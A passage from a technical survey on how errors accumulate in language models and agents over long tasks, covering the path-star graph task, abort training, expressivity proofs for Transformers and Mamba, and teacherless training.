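The premise of a constant error rate has some support. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) examines 10,664 runs by agents, which are language models that take many actions in a row to complete a task. It compares three ways success could decline with length: in a straight line, at a threshold, or geometrically, as it would with a constant error rate. Geometric decay fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, the threshold fitted best, and strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a critical length.

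The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. If so, the tasks an agent completes 80 per cent of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that they were a sixth to a quarter as long. Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), because a new statistical analysis by Gus Hamilton had convinced him that agents become less likely to fail as a task proceeds.

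Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this conclusion does not follow from the success rates either. The average failure rate across easy and hard tasks can fall even if the rate does not fall within any single task. Suppose an agent has a 10 per cent chance of failing at each step of half its tasks, and a 1 per cent chance at each step of the other half. Its average failure rate at the first step is 5.5 per cent. After fifty steps it has failed at nearly all the hard tasks, so the rate among the surviving runs is only about 1.1 per cent. Zhao proves that if success declines slowly enough with task length, the failure rate within each task could be falling, constant or rising.

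Measuring accuracy step by step avoids this problem. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning, because the prompt specifies each step. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant error rate of 1 per cent per turn, 86 per cent of runs would have had no mistakes. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. *LongProc* (2025), a benchmark of long structured outputs, also reports that the error rate per entry generally rose with output length, though Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate stayed nearly constant on two tasks.

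*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) proposes that the error rate rises steadily with each step, by about 0.1 percentage points in the paper's fit for GPT-4o. GPT-4o solved 78 per cent of permutation puzzles that required ten moves. At a constant error rate, it would have solved 47 per cent at thirty moves and 29 per cent at fifty, but its accuracy was 34 per cent at thirty and below 10 per cent beyond fifty. A mix of easy and hard puzzles, each with a constant error rate, cannot explain the difference, because the average error rate would then fall with each step. However, longer puzzles may be harder at every step, and Guo and colleagues fitted the error rate to the overall accuracy curve without measuring it at each step.

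Zhao found that longer tasks can be harder from the start. In four preregistered experiments with two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which both versions of the task shared. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to cause most of the effect in one model and about half in the other. A decline in accuracy with length therefore does not always mean that errors have accumulated.

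Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject the constant error rate for another reason. They argue that errors are concentrated in the 5 to 10 per cent of tokens that depend on distant context, while the rest become easier to predict as the text grows. This concentration alone doesn't make the whole answer more likely to be correct. If 20 of 200 tokens each have a 10 per cent chance of being wrong and the rest are always right, the average error rate is still 1 per cent, and the whole answer is correct only 12 per cent of the time. Accuracy avoids exponential decay only if the number of critical tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that the quantities in their model have not yet been measured together on a single benchmark.

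### Errors that follow errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's errors are independent of one another by editing the record of a run so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong, then measuring its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong totals rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect when the record had no errors, but they also did worse when it had some. Guo and colleagues likewise found that an error at one step made an error at the next more likely.

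Agents doing realistic work show the same pattern. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and biological data analysis. In the first two fields, where they had labels for every step, a wrong step made the next one 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong.

This dependence does not change the chance of a perfect answer. By the chain rule, that chance is the product of the accuracies at each step given that every earlier step was correct, so what happens after the first error doesn't affect it. The formula therefore assumes constant accuracy as long as all earlier steps are correct, but not independence between errors. Dependence hurts the model when a partly wrong answer has some value or when the model could still recover, because after one mistake it is more likely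 to make another than to repair the first.

Unlike the other models in the experiment with edited records, versions of Qwen3 trained to write out their reasoning before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever share of the earlier answers was wrong. Sinha and colleagues observed that the written reasoning did not refer back to previous answers, which may be why the errors did no harm. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models without this training, but asking them to check their answers removed only part of the harm from earlier errors.

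Reasoning also made much longer tasks possible. In a single turn, GPT-5, released in 2025, could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80 per cent accuracy. If the error rate was constant, that is about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. The formula still applies, but 1 per cent is far too high an error rate to assume for this model and task.

The premise that models never recover from mistakes is also false. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents still solved the task in 30.5 per cent of cases after making a first mistake, though in 38.5 per cent they never noticed the mistake. Recovery depended on the task and on feedback from the environment. Software agents tended to overlook their mistakes but recovered because the environment exposed them, while computer-use agents noticed more of their mistakes but remained stuck.

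Even when evidence of an error is available, agents may not use it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs. In 72 per cent of them, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it does not measure how often agents recover.

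Keeping several possibilities open does not guarantee recovery either, because a chance to reconsider is of little use to a model that cannot tell which alternative is better. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) compares decision methods in deterministic environments. Methods that chose the best-looking next step rarely recovered from an early error. Beam search also rarely recovered. It carries several partial answers forward but, in this experiment, also scored them one step at a time. Only methods that looked ahead and evaluated whole sequences of steps recovered consistently.

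### An error at the first step

The accumulation formula describes a model that usually predicts the next token correctly when its input is correct so far. Bachmann and Nagarajan reply that the critics assume teacher forcing produces such a model, when it may not. In the path-star task, the network guesses the first node. This is the first real decision in the answer, so no earlier errors can have accumulated.

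They also checked whether errors accumulate later in the path. They trained GPT-Mini on graphs with paths of various lengths, then gave it the correct first node and let it generate the rest. Accuracy hardly fell, even on paths of 40 nodes. The chance that all tokens so far were correct declined exponentially, as the formula predicts, but so slowly that it was still very high at the goal. Errors therefore do compound in this task, but this explains very little of the failure.

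Bachmann and Nagarajan then prove that the two failures are distinct by describing two predictors, each with only one of the failures. One predictor picks the first node at random and then follows the edges perfectly. It finds the right path with probability $1/d$, but always succeeds if given the first node. The other has a small probability of error $\epsilon$ at each node, including the first. It has learned the plan but will still fail if the path is long enough.

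Path length affects the second predictor's accuracy but not the first's. With two paths and an error rate of 1 per cent for each node after the start, the second predictor would write 96 per cent of five-node paths correctly, 68 per cent of 40-node paths and 14 per cent of 200-node paths. The first would score 50 per cent on all of them. GPT-Mini's results, close to 50 per cent with both five and twenty nodes, fit the first predictor. The proof does not rule out a network having both problems, which may well happen on a harder task.

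### What a wrapper can repair

A program that checks and redirects the finished model could find the correct path on the four smaller path-star graphs that Bachmann and Nagarajan tested. On these graphs, all three of their networks had learned to follow a path from any neighbour of the start node, so the program could give the network each neighbour in turn, let it complete the path, and keep the path that ends at the goal. With ten paths, this would take at most ten attempts and 5.5 on average. It would not work on the graph with twenty paths, where the networks had not learned to follow edges. Taken literally, then, Bachmann and Nagarajan are wrong about the path-star graph when they conclude that no such "post-hoc wrapper" can recover a plan from a network that fails at the first node.

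The program could also draw complete answers at random until one ended at the goal. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $\pi$, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-\pi)^K$$

With $\pi = 0.1$, ten attempts give a 65 per cent chance of success and 44 attempts give 99 per cent.

Retrying routes until one reaches the goal is practical only because the graph contains a single choice. If the route required three successive choices among ten branches, and the program could check only the final node, it might have to try 1,000 routes, or 100,000 with five choices. A program that could check each choice as soon as the model made it would need at most 30 attempts for three choices, because the numbers would add up instead of multiplying. But in the path-star graph, a program can't tell the right first node from a wrong one without following the path.

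Failures of execution take far fewer attempts to repair. The predictor that writes 68 per cent of 40-node paths correctly would succeed at least once in three independent attempts about 97 per cent of the time. Extra branches would not increase the number of attempts needed as long as its accuracy at each node stayed the same.

The claim about wrappers therefore holds in a narrower form. A network that gives all the possible first nodes equal probability has no information about which one leads to the goal, so no program can extract any from it. In an exhaustive search, the program does the planning, and the network only supplies edges that the program could have read from the prompt.

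Retries also help less if a model tends to repeat its mistakes. The figure of 98 per cent for 200 tokens assumed that the second attempt was independent of the first. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of cases in METR's data where an agent attempted the same task several times. All the attempts had the same outcome in 83 per cent of these cases, compared with about 60 per cent expected if the attempts were independent. So an agent that has failed a task once is more likely than average to fail it again. A path-star network that always writes its most probable token would write the same first node every time, so the program has to sample from the network or force it to try the alternatives.

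### Models that learn to abort

A program can easily check where a path ends, but many tasks have no such test. In *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning* (October 2026), Feng, Zhong and colleagues trained small Transformers to detect some of their own errors. In the main experiment, each network memorised one fixed graph, then had to write a path between a given start and target.

Half of the training examples were correct paths. The others began correctly, continued with a step between two nodes that no edge connects, and ended with an abort token. Only the abort token counted towards the loss in these examples, so the network learned to flag the bad step without learning to produce it. During generation, a program discarded any answer in which the network wrote the abort token and started again from the prompt, up to 100 attempts.

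The network needs the current node and the target to choose a valid step, but it has to compare the current node with the previous node to detect an invalid one. Feng and colleagues prove that a score computed by adding a number for the previous node to a number for the current node cannot detect invalid steps in every graph. If a graph has edges from A to C and from B to D, but not from A to D or from B to C, the scores of the two real edges have the same sum as those of the two missing edges, so no threshold can separate real edges from missing ones.

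The trained networks relied on the previous node. After an invalid step, they assigned the abort token an average probability of 0.99. Removing all attention to the previous node reduced this to 0.008.

Feng and colleagues also tested networks on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining three numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, and on finding routes through a maze. An invalid step was an equation with a wrong result in Countdown and a move through a wall in the maze. The table gives the results with retries. The graph results are for the largest networks, and all the networks were trained on an equal mix of correct and faulty examples.

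| Task | Valid answers | Average attempts without abort training | Average attempts with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs | From 95.0–98.3% to 98.9–99.7% | 1.01 | 1.03–1.09 |
| Countdown | Up 8.2 percentage points, from about 41% | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| Mazes | Up 9.3 percentage points | 1 | 1.70 |

On graphs and Countdown, the program also rejected answers that did not end at the target, including those from the baseline networks. The differences in the table therefore come from abort training, which affects both the network and the retries. On Countdown, the share of valid answers on the first attempt rose by 3.0 percentage points, which retrying cannot explain. But on the largest graphs, abort training lowered the smaller networks' first-attempt share by about 11 points.

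The method works best when the network is accurate. On graphs, the largest networks produced a valid path in more than 90 per cent of single attempts, and an occasional restart removed most of the remaining invalid steps. On Countdown, the program still failed on 51 per cent of problems. In nearly all of these failures, the program accepted a wrong answer because the network did not detect an arithmetic error or the use of an unavailable number.

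The maze results are the most relevant to the path-star task. Abort training reduced the share of returned routes that crossed a wall from 22.5 to 13.7 per cent, but the share that ended in the wrong place stayed between 20 and 23 per cent. Every move in such a route can be legal, so there may be no illegal move to trigger an abort, and the program did not check the end point in this task.

A wrong first node in the path-star task is an error of the same sort. The graph has an edge from 12 to 44, so a network trained to recognise invalid steps would not flag it. To reject 44 immediately, the network would have to determine whether it leads to 58. This takes the same chain of lookups as choosing the right node, so for a network that cannot learn to choose, detecting the error at that point is no easier to learn.

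### Backtracking in written reasoning

A model can abandon a token without erasing it. It can write 12, 44, 90, 23, note that 23 is not the goal, and start again with 12, 7. Once it has written 23, it only has to compare that node with the goal to detect the error. The final answer can be correct even though the wrong path remains in the text above it.

Feng and colleagues describe several earlier attempts to teach models to search in this way. Gandhi and colleagues, in *Stream of Search* (2024), trained models on complete search records, including mistakes and backtracking. Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on wrong actions followed by corrections. Their models learned to recognise mistakes, but the corrections did not increase the share of valid plans.

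Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a token that sends the search back to an earlier state instead of to the prompt, which can save a lot of work. At an error rate of 1 per cent per token, a program that restarts a 200-token answer from the beginning needs 28 attempts for a 98 per cent chance of getting one fully correct. A program that detects each error immediately and steps back one token regenerates only two tokens on average. Feng and colleagues compared the two training methods on Countdown, using both restarts and partial returns. Training on the abort token alone did better with either, which suggests that the training signal mattered as well as the retry method.

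Such methods can make a path-star answer correct by letting the network recover from a wrong first choice, but they don't explain why the network guesses. The networks that Bachmann and Nagarajan trained on reversed answers succeeded on the four smaller graphs, although they still generated one token at a time and could not take any back. Since the networks could not backtrack in either experiment, this limitation cannot by itself have caused the failure.

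Changing the decoder alone would not make these networks backtrack in writing. Their training answers contained only correct paths, so they never saw a path that ended at the wrong node or an example of abandoning one. To teach backtracking, developers can change the training by adding such examples, as Gandhi and colleagues did, or by using reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers.

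## What proofs say each architecture can express and can learn

When a network guesses the first node, it may be unable to express a solution or it may have failed to learn one, and a failed run looks the same in both cases. Proofs can help distinguish them by constructing a network that solves the task, or by establishing the minimum number of layers or amount of training that any solution needs.

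### Finding the first node by doubling

In 2024, Frydenlund wrote several solutions to the path-star task in RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the layers of a Transformer. A valid RASP program proves that at least one Transformer can perform the computation, but not that training would find it. The simplest programs follow the paths one edge at a time, so the number of layers they need grows in proportion to the path length. For a more complicated program, it grows only with the logarithm of the length.

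In a path of eight nodes, numbered in order here for readability, node 1 is the start and node 8 is the goal. The network has to find node 2. Going back from the goal one edge at a time takes six lookups. Alternatively, each node can start with a pointer to the previous node on its path, except that node 2 points to itself because it is next to the start. In each round, every node replaces its pointer with the pointer of the node it points to.

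| Pointer of node | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| After round 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| After round 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| After round 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In round 2, for example, node 8 points to 6 and node 6 points to 4, so node 8 switches to 4. Each round doubles how far the pointers reach, so three rounds are enough. A path of twenty nodes takes five rounds instead of eighteen lookups. A Transformer can work this way because attention updates all positions at once. Frydenlund's program stores its pointers in the separator tokens after each edge and uses a few attention operations per round.

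This program works only without a causal mask, because information has to travel between edges in both directions. For causal networks, Frydenlund wrote another program, with separate rules for the two orders in which connecting edges can appear. This second program needs a number of layers proportional to the path length. It also needs the start and goal to come before the graph, whereas Bachmann and Nagarajan's prompts put them after it.

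Their order allows a simpler method, because the last position in the prompt can attend to every edge. In the first layer, the token at the end of each edge copies the label at its beginning. The last position can then look up 58 in the next layer and get 31, and look up 31 in the layer after that and get 7. This takes four layers for a path of five nodes and nineteen for a path of twenty. GPT-2 Large's 36 layers are enough for both paths. GPT-Mini's twelve are enough only for the shorter one, so it may still be unable to express a solution for paths of twenty nodes.

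### Multi-hop lookup in Transformers and recurrent networks

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a causal network can also use doubling if all the lookups run in the same direction. In the paper's task, the network reads a string such as "baebcabebdea" and starts from the last letter, a. The previous a was followed by b, so one hop gives b. The last b before that one was followed by c, so two hops give c. Each hop leads further to the left, and a causal network can always attend to positions on its left.

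For $k$ hops, a Transformer needs at most $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers, with one attention head per layer and vectors whose length does not grow with the text, so six layers are enough for sixteen hops. If a standard conjecture about parallel computing is true, Transformers with short vectors cannot do much better when the number of hops grows with the text.

Sanford and colleagues also trained small Transformers on the task, and the results matched the theorem. Four-layer networks learned up to four hops, five-layer networks up to eight, and six-layer networks up to sixteen. Their attention patterns corresponded closely to intermediate results in the proof. So gradient descent can find a doubling solution. But the number of hops in each training example varied at random from 0 to 16, so the networks could learn short chains as well as long ones, whereas all the paths in the path-star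 experiments had the same length.

*The Belief State Transformer* cites these constructions as evidence that Transformers can represent the path-star solution, and concludes that the problem lies in optimisation. This is sound for short paths, but the multi-hop theorem does not cover shuffled edges, where lookups run in both directions.

Sanford and colleagues prove that recurrent networks, including Mamba, need either at least $k$ layers or vectors of a length at least proportional to $N/k^6$ to make $k$ hops in a text of $N$ tokens. Such a network reads the text from left to right, but the hops go from right to left. By the time the network has determined which letter to look up, it has already passed the answer, so it must have stored that part of the text or read it again in the next layer. The proof uses results on communication between several people who each hold part of the data and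 can exchange only short messages.

This difference between the two architectures favours the Transformer on long texts, but it does not explain Mamba's failure on the path-star task. A graph with ten paths of five nodes has 40 edges and requires three lookups. Even if the prompt contained 300 tokens, $N/k^6$ would be only about 0.4, while Mamba's vectors had a length of 784. Mamba also had twelve layers, more than the three that the theorem would require with shorter vectors. On paths of twenty nodes it had fewer layers than lookups, but $18^6$ is about 34 million, so the required vector length is again negligible unless the theorem's unspecified constant is enormous. The bound therefore permits a solution in all these cases but does not prove that one exists, and neither Frydenlund nor Sanford and colleagues construct one for Mamba.

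### Limits at a fixed depth

Other proofs compare networks whose depth stays fixed as the input grows without limit to circuits of logic gates. These gates include threshold gates, which output 1 if at least a certain number of their inputs are 1. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input's length. These circuits can do many operations in parallel but only a fixed number of steps in sequence.

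Earlier work had shown that Transformers can solve only problems in TC⁰. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, prove the same for Mamba and for S4, one of its predecessors. This is surprising at first, because Mamba updates its state once per token and so seems to perform as many steps as there are tokens. But the updates are linear, so one can write the state after token $t$ as a single sum:

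$$h_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \left( \prod_{k=j+1}^{t} A_k \right) B_j x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the layer's input at token $j$, $B_j$ determines how it enters the state, and the matrices $A_k$ determine how much of it remains after each later token. In Mamba these matrices are diagonal, so multiplying them only requires multiplying the numbers in each diagonal position separately. Threshold circuits of fixed depth can multiply and add long lists of numbers, so they can compute the whole recurrence. The argument fails if the network applies a nonlinear function at each update, or if the $A_k$ are full matrices that depend on the input.

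One problem that is probably outside TC⁰ is tracking where a particular ball ends up when five balls are rearranged by a list of instructions such as "swap balls 1 and 3, then balls 3 and 5". This problem is among the hardest in a class called NC¹, which most computer scientists believe is larger than TC⁰. If they are right, no Transformer or Mamba of fixed depth can solve it for lists of every length, but an ordinary recurrent network with a nonlinear update can do so with a single layer.

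Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in training. On a closely related problem, a one-layer recurrent network learned to handle long sequences, while Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew. These three also needed more layers on an easier problem known to be in TC⁰. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that the networks may have been unable to express a fixed-depth solution, or that training may have failed to find one.

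The bound also applies to path-star graphs, because a graph with five paths can encode the five balls. Each level of the graph has five nodes, one for each place a ball can be, and the edges to the next level represent one instruction. To find the first node that leads to the goal, a network must trace one ball back through the whole list. So if the conjecture is true, no Transformer or Mamba of fixed depth can solve the path-star task with five paths at every length.

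A network can avoid this limit if its depth grows with the length of the input. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a logarithmic number of layers is enough for graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one given node to another. A Transformer with $d$ layers can solve it for any graph of up to $2^{(d-20)/2}$ nodes. For 36 layers, the depth of GPT-2 Large, that is 256 nodes, more than the 81 in the largest path-star graph that Bachmann and Nagarajan used. However, the construction uses some attention heads without a causal mask, and all of GPT-2 Large's heads have one. The formula gives no guarantee for twelve layers, though this does not mean that a twelve-layer network must fail.

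Writing down intermediate steps also lifts the limit. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, explain that a Transformer has to store each new state in a higher layer than the one before, until it runs out of layers. If it writes the state as a token instead, that token re-enters the network at the lowest layer. They consider this remedy inefficient, but according to *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025), Transformers that are allowed to write any number of intermediate tokens are universal approximators. Even one layer can then make $k$ hops, although Sanford and colleagues prove that it must write at least $k$ tokens unless its vectors are very long. Reversing the path-star answer has the same effect as writing down intermediate steps.

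The limits on depth could therefore explain failures on ever longer paths, but they do not explain the failures on paths of five nodes. Those paths require only three lookups, and GPT-Mini solved the two-path version after teacherless training. If depth were the obstacle, shorter paths and more layers should also have helped, but neither made a difference. Frydenlund also tried a larger causal network, with the goal placed first and extra training examples for each graph, and it failed in every run.

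### Searching for a chain of steps

Bachmann and Nagarajan make a formal argument about learning that begins where the Clever Hans cheat leaves off, with the first node as the only remaining source of training signal. They describe the solution as a chain of $l$ subroutines, each from a set $C$ of candidates. Their Proposition 3 states that if a change to any one subroutine changes the answer completely, then the time needed to learn the chain from that answer alone is at least of the order of

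$$|C|^{\,l}$$

They suggest a possible subroutine that finds the current node in the list of edges and outputs the token $k$ places before it. In the edge 31→58, the arrow is also a token, so going back from 58 to 31 requires $k = 2$. With $k = 1$, the rule would output the arrow.

Suppose there are ten candidates, from $k = 1$ to $k = 10$, and the path has five nodes. The three lookups can then use any of 1,000 chains of rules, only one of which is correct. Another 27 chains have exactly two correct steps, but they predict the first node no better than the 729 with no correct steps. If each lookup had its own target, the learner could find the rules one by one in at most 30 attempts. For a path of twenty nodes, there are $10^{18}$ chains, but with separate targets the learner would need at most 180 attempts.

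The exponential follows almost directly from the assumptions, so the main question is whether they hold for a real network. The proposition assumes that each subroutine either works or fails and that the learner gets no partial credit. But a Transformer's attention can give weight to several rules at once. If it gave equal weight to all ten candidates at each of the three steps, the correct chain would still contribute a thousandth of the result, which would give the learner a weak signal.

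A search through 1,000 chains is also too small to explain the failure on paths of five nodes, because GPT-Mini and Mamba trained on up to 100 million examples, counting repeats. Either the real set of candidates is much larger than ten, or something else makes the first node hard to learn.

Bachmann and Nagarajan name several exceptions. Pretraining may have taught the network the task or biased it towards the right chain. If the path has only three nodes, a single lookup from the goal finds the first node. And if the network is strongly biased towards repeating the same subroutine at every step, it has to test only ten chains instead of 1,000.

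The exception for repeated subroutines applies to the path-star task in principle, because every step back along the path is the same operation. But an ordinary Transformer has separate weights in each layer, so a lookup learned in one layer is not automatically learned in the next. A network that applied the same layer repeatedly would have more of the required bias toward reusing an operation. The architecture can therefore affect how hard the search is, even though the proposition does not mention architecture.

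They also make an exception for small graphs, where a network could memorise the possible arrangements of edges without regard to the labels. This takes about as many examples as there are orders of the edges. Two paths of five nodes have eight edges, which can appear in $8! = 40{,}320$ orders, so the 200,000 training examples covered each order about five times on average. Under this exception, the networks could have solved the new graphs from memory, but they stayed at chance. Frydenlund's two million examples covered each order about fifty times, with the same result. A network therefore may not find an easier solution even when one exists.

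*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) proves a more rigorous result about chains of steps, for learners that can use only approximate averages over the training data. Gradient descent is roughly such a learner, since it averages the gradients of many examples. For such a learner to learn an unknown function composed of $k$ steps over $N$ elements, either the number of examples or the running time must be at least $N^{\Omega(k)}$, where the exponent $\Omega(k)$ grows at least in proportion to $k$. Yet about $Nk$ examples contain enough information to determine the function. With $N = 10$ and $k = 5$, that is about 50 examples, while the lower bound would be 100,000 if the exponent were exactly $k$.

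So the data can contain the answer long before gradient descent can find it. The theorem does not apply directly to the path-star task, where the network has to learn one simple lookup rule instead of an arbitrary unknown function.

### Path-star graphs and parity

*The Belief State Transformer* supports its claim about parity with a reduction that turns any bit string into a path-star graph with two paths. The paths leave the start, node 0, through nodes 1 and −1. Each bit then determines the next edge of both paths. If the bit is 0, each path stays on its current side, as in 1→2 and −1→−2, and if it is 1, the paths switch sides, as in 1→−2 and −1→2. The goal is the last node on the positive side.

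The bits 1, 0, 1 give the following edges after the first nodes:

1→−2, −1→2; 2→3, −2→−3; 3→−4, −3→4.

The path back from the goal 4 leads through −3 and −2 to 1. If the last bit were 0, it would lead through 3 and 2 to −1. Each 1 in the string switches the path between positive and negative nodes, so the correct first node is 1 if the string contains an even number of ones and −1 if it contains an odd number. Any method that finds the first node in all such graphs therefore also computes parity.

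Parity is easy to express. *M$^2$RNN* (2026), a paper on recurrent networks, mentions it as a simple problem within TC⁰. It is hard to learn because knowing some of the bits is no help unless one knows all of them. To see this, write each bit as $s_i = +1$ for a 0 and $s_i = -1$ for a 1. The product $s_1 s_2 \cdots s_n$ is then $+1$ for an even number of ones and $-1$ for an odd number. Suppose the bits are random and a network's output $g$ ignores at least one of them, say $s_n$. The average agreement between the output and the correct answer is

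$$\mathbb{E}[s_1 s_2 \cdots s_n \, g] = \mathbb{E}[s_n]\;\mathbb{E}[s_1 \cdots s_{n-1}\, g] = 0$$

because $s_n$ is positive and negative equally often. A network that takes 17 of 18 bits into account does no better than one that ignores them all.

Gradient descent therefore has no gradual improvement to follow. Suppose the target is the parity of an unknown subset of the $n$ bits. There are $2^n$ possible subsets, or 262,144 for 18 bits, and their parity functions are uncorrelated with one another. One gradient can contain noticeable information about only a few of them. For a typical target, the useful part of the gradient shrinks exponentially with $n$, until it is too small to detect among the random differences between batches of examples.

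In the theorem, however, the selection is known, because the function depends on all the bits. A network could in principle start training with weights that already approximate this one function. *The Belief State Transformer* therefore presents the claim that learning it takes exponential resources as a conjecture, and cites experiments in which standard gradient-based training had difficulty with it.

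The reduction also implies little about short paths. A five-node path encodes only three bits, so a network could memorise the answers for all eight strings. Parity becomes a serious obstacle only on longer paths, such as a twenty-node path, which encodes 18 bits. The path-star task is harder than parity on the same number of bits, because arbitrary labels and shuffled edges hide the bits from the network. The proof also uses special graphs whose labels reveal how far each node is from the start. The theorem establishes that a complete solution must be able to compute parity, but not how many of Bachmann and Nagarajan's random graphs a network must train on to learn such a solution.

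### Gradient descent as a separate cause

The constructions and depth limits depend on the architecture, specifically on whether the network has a causal mask, whether it uses attention or a recurrent state, and whether its updates are linear or nonlinear. Proposition 3 and the parity theorem do not refer to Transformers or Mamba and would apply to any network that had to learn the first node from the same signal.

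These two arguments involve the training objective only through their premise that the later answer tokens no longer help. Given that premise, the difficulty comes from gradient descent, which improves a network in small steps and so makes little progress when a partial solution is no better than none. Hardness for gradient descent is therefore a third possible cause, alongside the objective and the architecture. The next-token loss does favour the right solution, since it reaches its minimum only when the network also predicts the first node correctly, but gradient descent does not reach that minimum.

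This fits GPT-2 Large's failure to learn the first node even when that was its only target. Frydenlund (2025) attributed the difficulty to the task being minimal, which prevents a network from breaking it into smaller tasks.

If so, the same network with the same objective should succeed when the examples either let it learn the steps separately or make the chain unnecessary. There is some evidence for both. Sanford and colleagues' networks learned long chains from a mixture of short and long ones. Noroozizadeh and colleagues' networks needed no chain once they had stored the graph in their weights. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) states a condition on the data in its subtitle, "But Only with the Right Data".

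## Experiments that change the training objective

If the first node is hard to learn because the later answer tokens stop helping, the same network should succeed on the same graphs under an objective that keeps those tokens useful. Bachmann and Nagarajan tested this by removing the correct answer from the network's input during training. Later researchers mostly left it in and gave the network more to predict.

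### Teacherless training

Teacherless training replaces every answer token in the input with the same dummy token and leaves the targets unchanged. In the example with the path 12, 7, 31, 58, the network has to predict 31 from the prompt and two dummy tokens instead of from 12 and 7. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log P_\theta(r_i \mid x, m_{<i})$$

where $m_{<i}$ stands for $i-1$ copies of the dummy token. The copies tell the network which position of the answer it is predicting, but nothing about the answer itself. The network therefore can't follow the edge from 7 to get 31 and has to work backwards from 58 instead.

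During generation, the finished network also receives dummy tokens in place of its own outputs, so it can produce the whole answer in one pass. Monea, Joulin and Grave proposed the method in 2023 to speed up generation. It suits tasks with a single right answer. If "7, 31" and "44, 90" were equally good, a network that chose each token without regard to the other would write an invalid mixture such as "7, 90" half the time. The change in generation can't explain better accuracy on the first node, because the network has no useful earlier output at that point under either method.

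The table gives the percentage of new graphs that each network solved after teacherless training. It includes graphs with two paths of ten nodes, which the main experiment did not include.

| Graph | GPT-Mini | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 nodes | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 2 paths of 10 nodes | 0.0 | 98.8 | 0.0 |
| 2 paths of 20 nodes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 paths of 5 nodes | 0.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
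| 10 paths of 5 nodes | 0.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
| 20 paths of 5 nodes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

GPT-2 Large solved four of the six graph shapes. On graphs with ten paths of five nodes, its accuracy rose from 10.3 per cent with teacher forcing to 97.8 per cent without it, although the architecture, pretrained weights and targets were the same. Its accuracy had stayed at chance when the first node was the only target. The later targets therefore help a network learn the first node, as long as the input does not reveal them.

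Networks that fail at teacherless training score zero, rather than at chance as they do under teacher forcing, because they have no edge-following rule to fall back on. Bachmann and Nagarajan report that in most of these cases the network could not even fit the training graphs.

Bachmann and Nagarajan also tracked GPT-2 Large's accuracy on each node as it trained on five paths of five nodes. It became accurate on the later nodes first, which is consistent with learning to work backwards from the goal. By the end of training, it had to find all the later nodes and store them internally before it could output the first. The two researchers point out that earlier theory does not fully explain this success. The theory shows that intermediate steps make hard problems learnable when the steps come before the answer, but here the helpful steps come after it.

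### Why Mamba did not recover

Mamba still failed on every graph with teacherless training, so this experiment supports the claim about the training objective only for Transformers. Mamba may have failed because it was not pretrained. GPT-2 Large was the only pretrained network and the only one to succeed on more than the smallest graph. It was also three times as deep as the others, and Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test the effects of pretraining and depth separately. GPT-Mini, which they trained from scratch like Mamba, failed on five of the six graph shapes. In *The Belief State Transformer*, a Transformer trained without a teacher likewise learned graphs with two paths of five nodes, but not five paths of five nodes or two paths of twenty. Mamba's scores are therefore not far from those of a small Transformer.

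Fitting the training data is also harder without the cheat, because the network has to derive every node between the start and the goal from the prompt. Finding the node next to the goal takes one lookup, but the network can learn little from the other nodes until it has learned that lookup.

Mamba's recurrent state may add another difficulty, though memory alone is probably not the obstacle. Mamba solved 98.5 per cent of the graphs with two paths of five nodes when it wrote the answer in reverse, so it could evidently look up an edge from its far end. But teacherless training requires several such lookups in a row inside the network. GPT-Mini did this on the smallest graph and Mamba did not, which is the only sign in these results of a difference due to architecture. A pretrained Mamba would have been a fairer comparison with GPT-2 Large.

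### Three-digit addition

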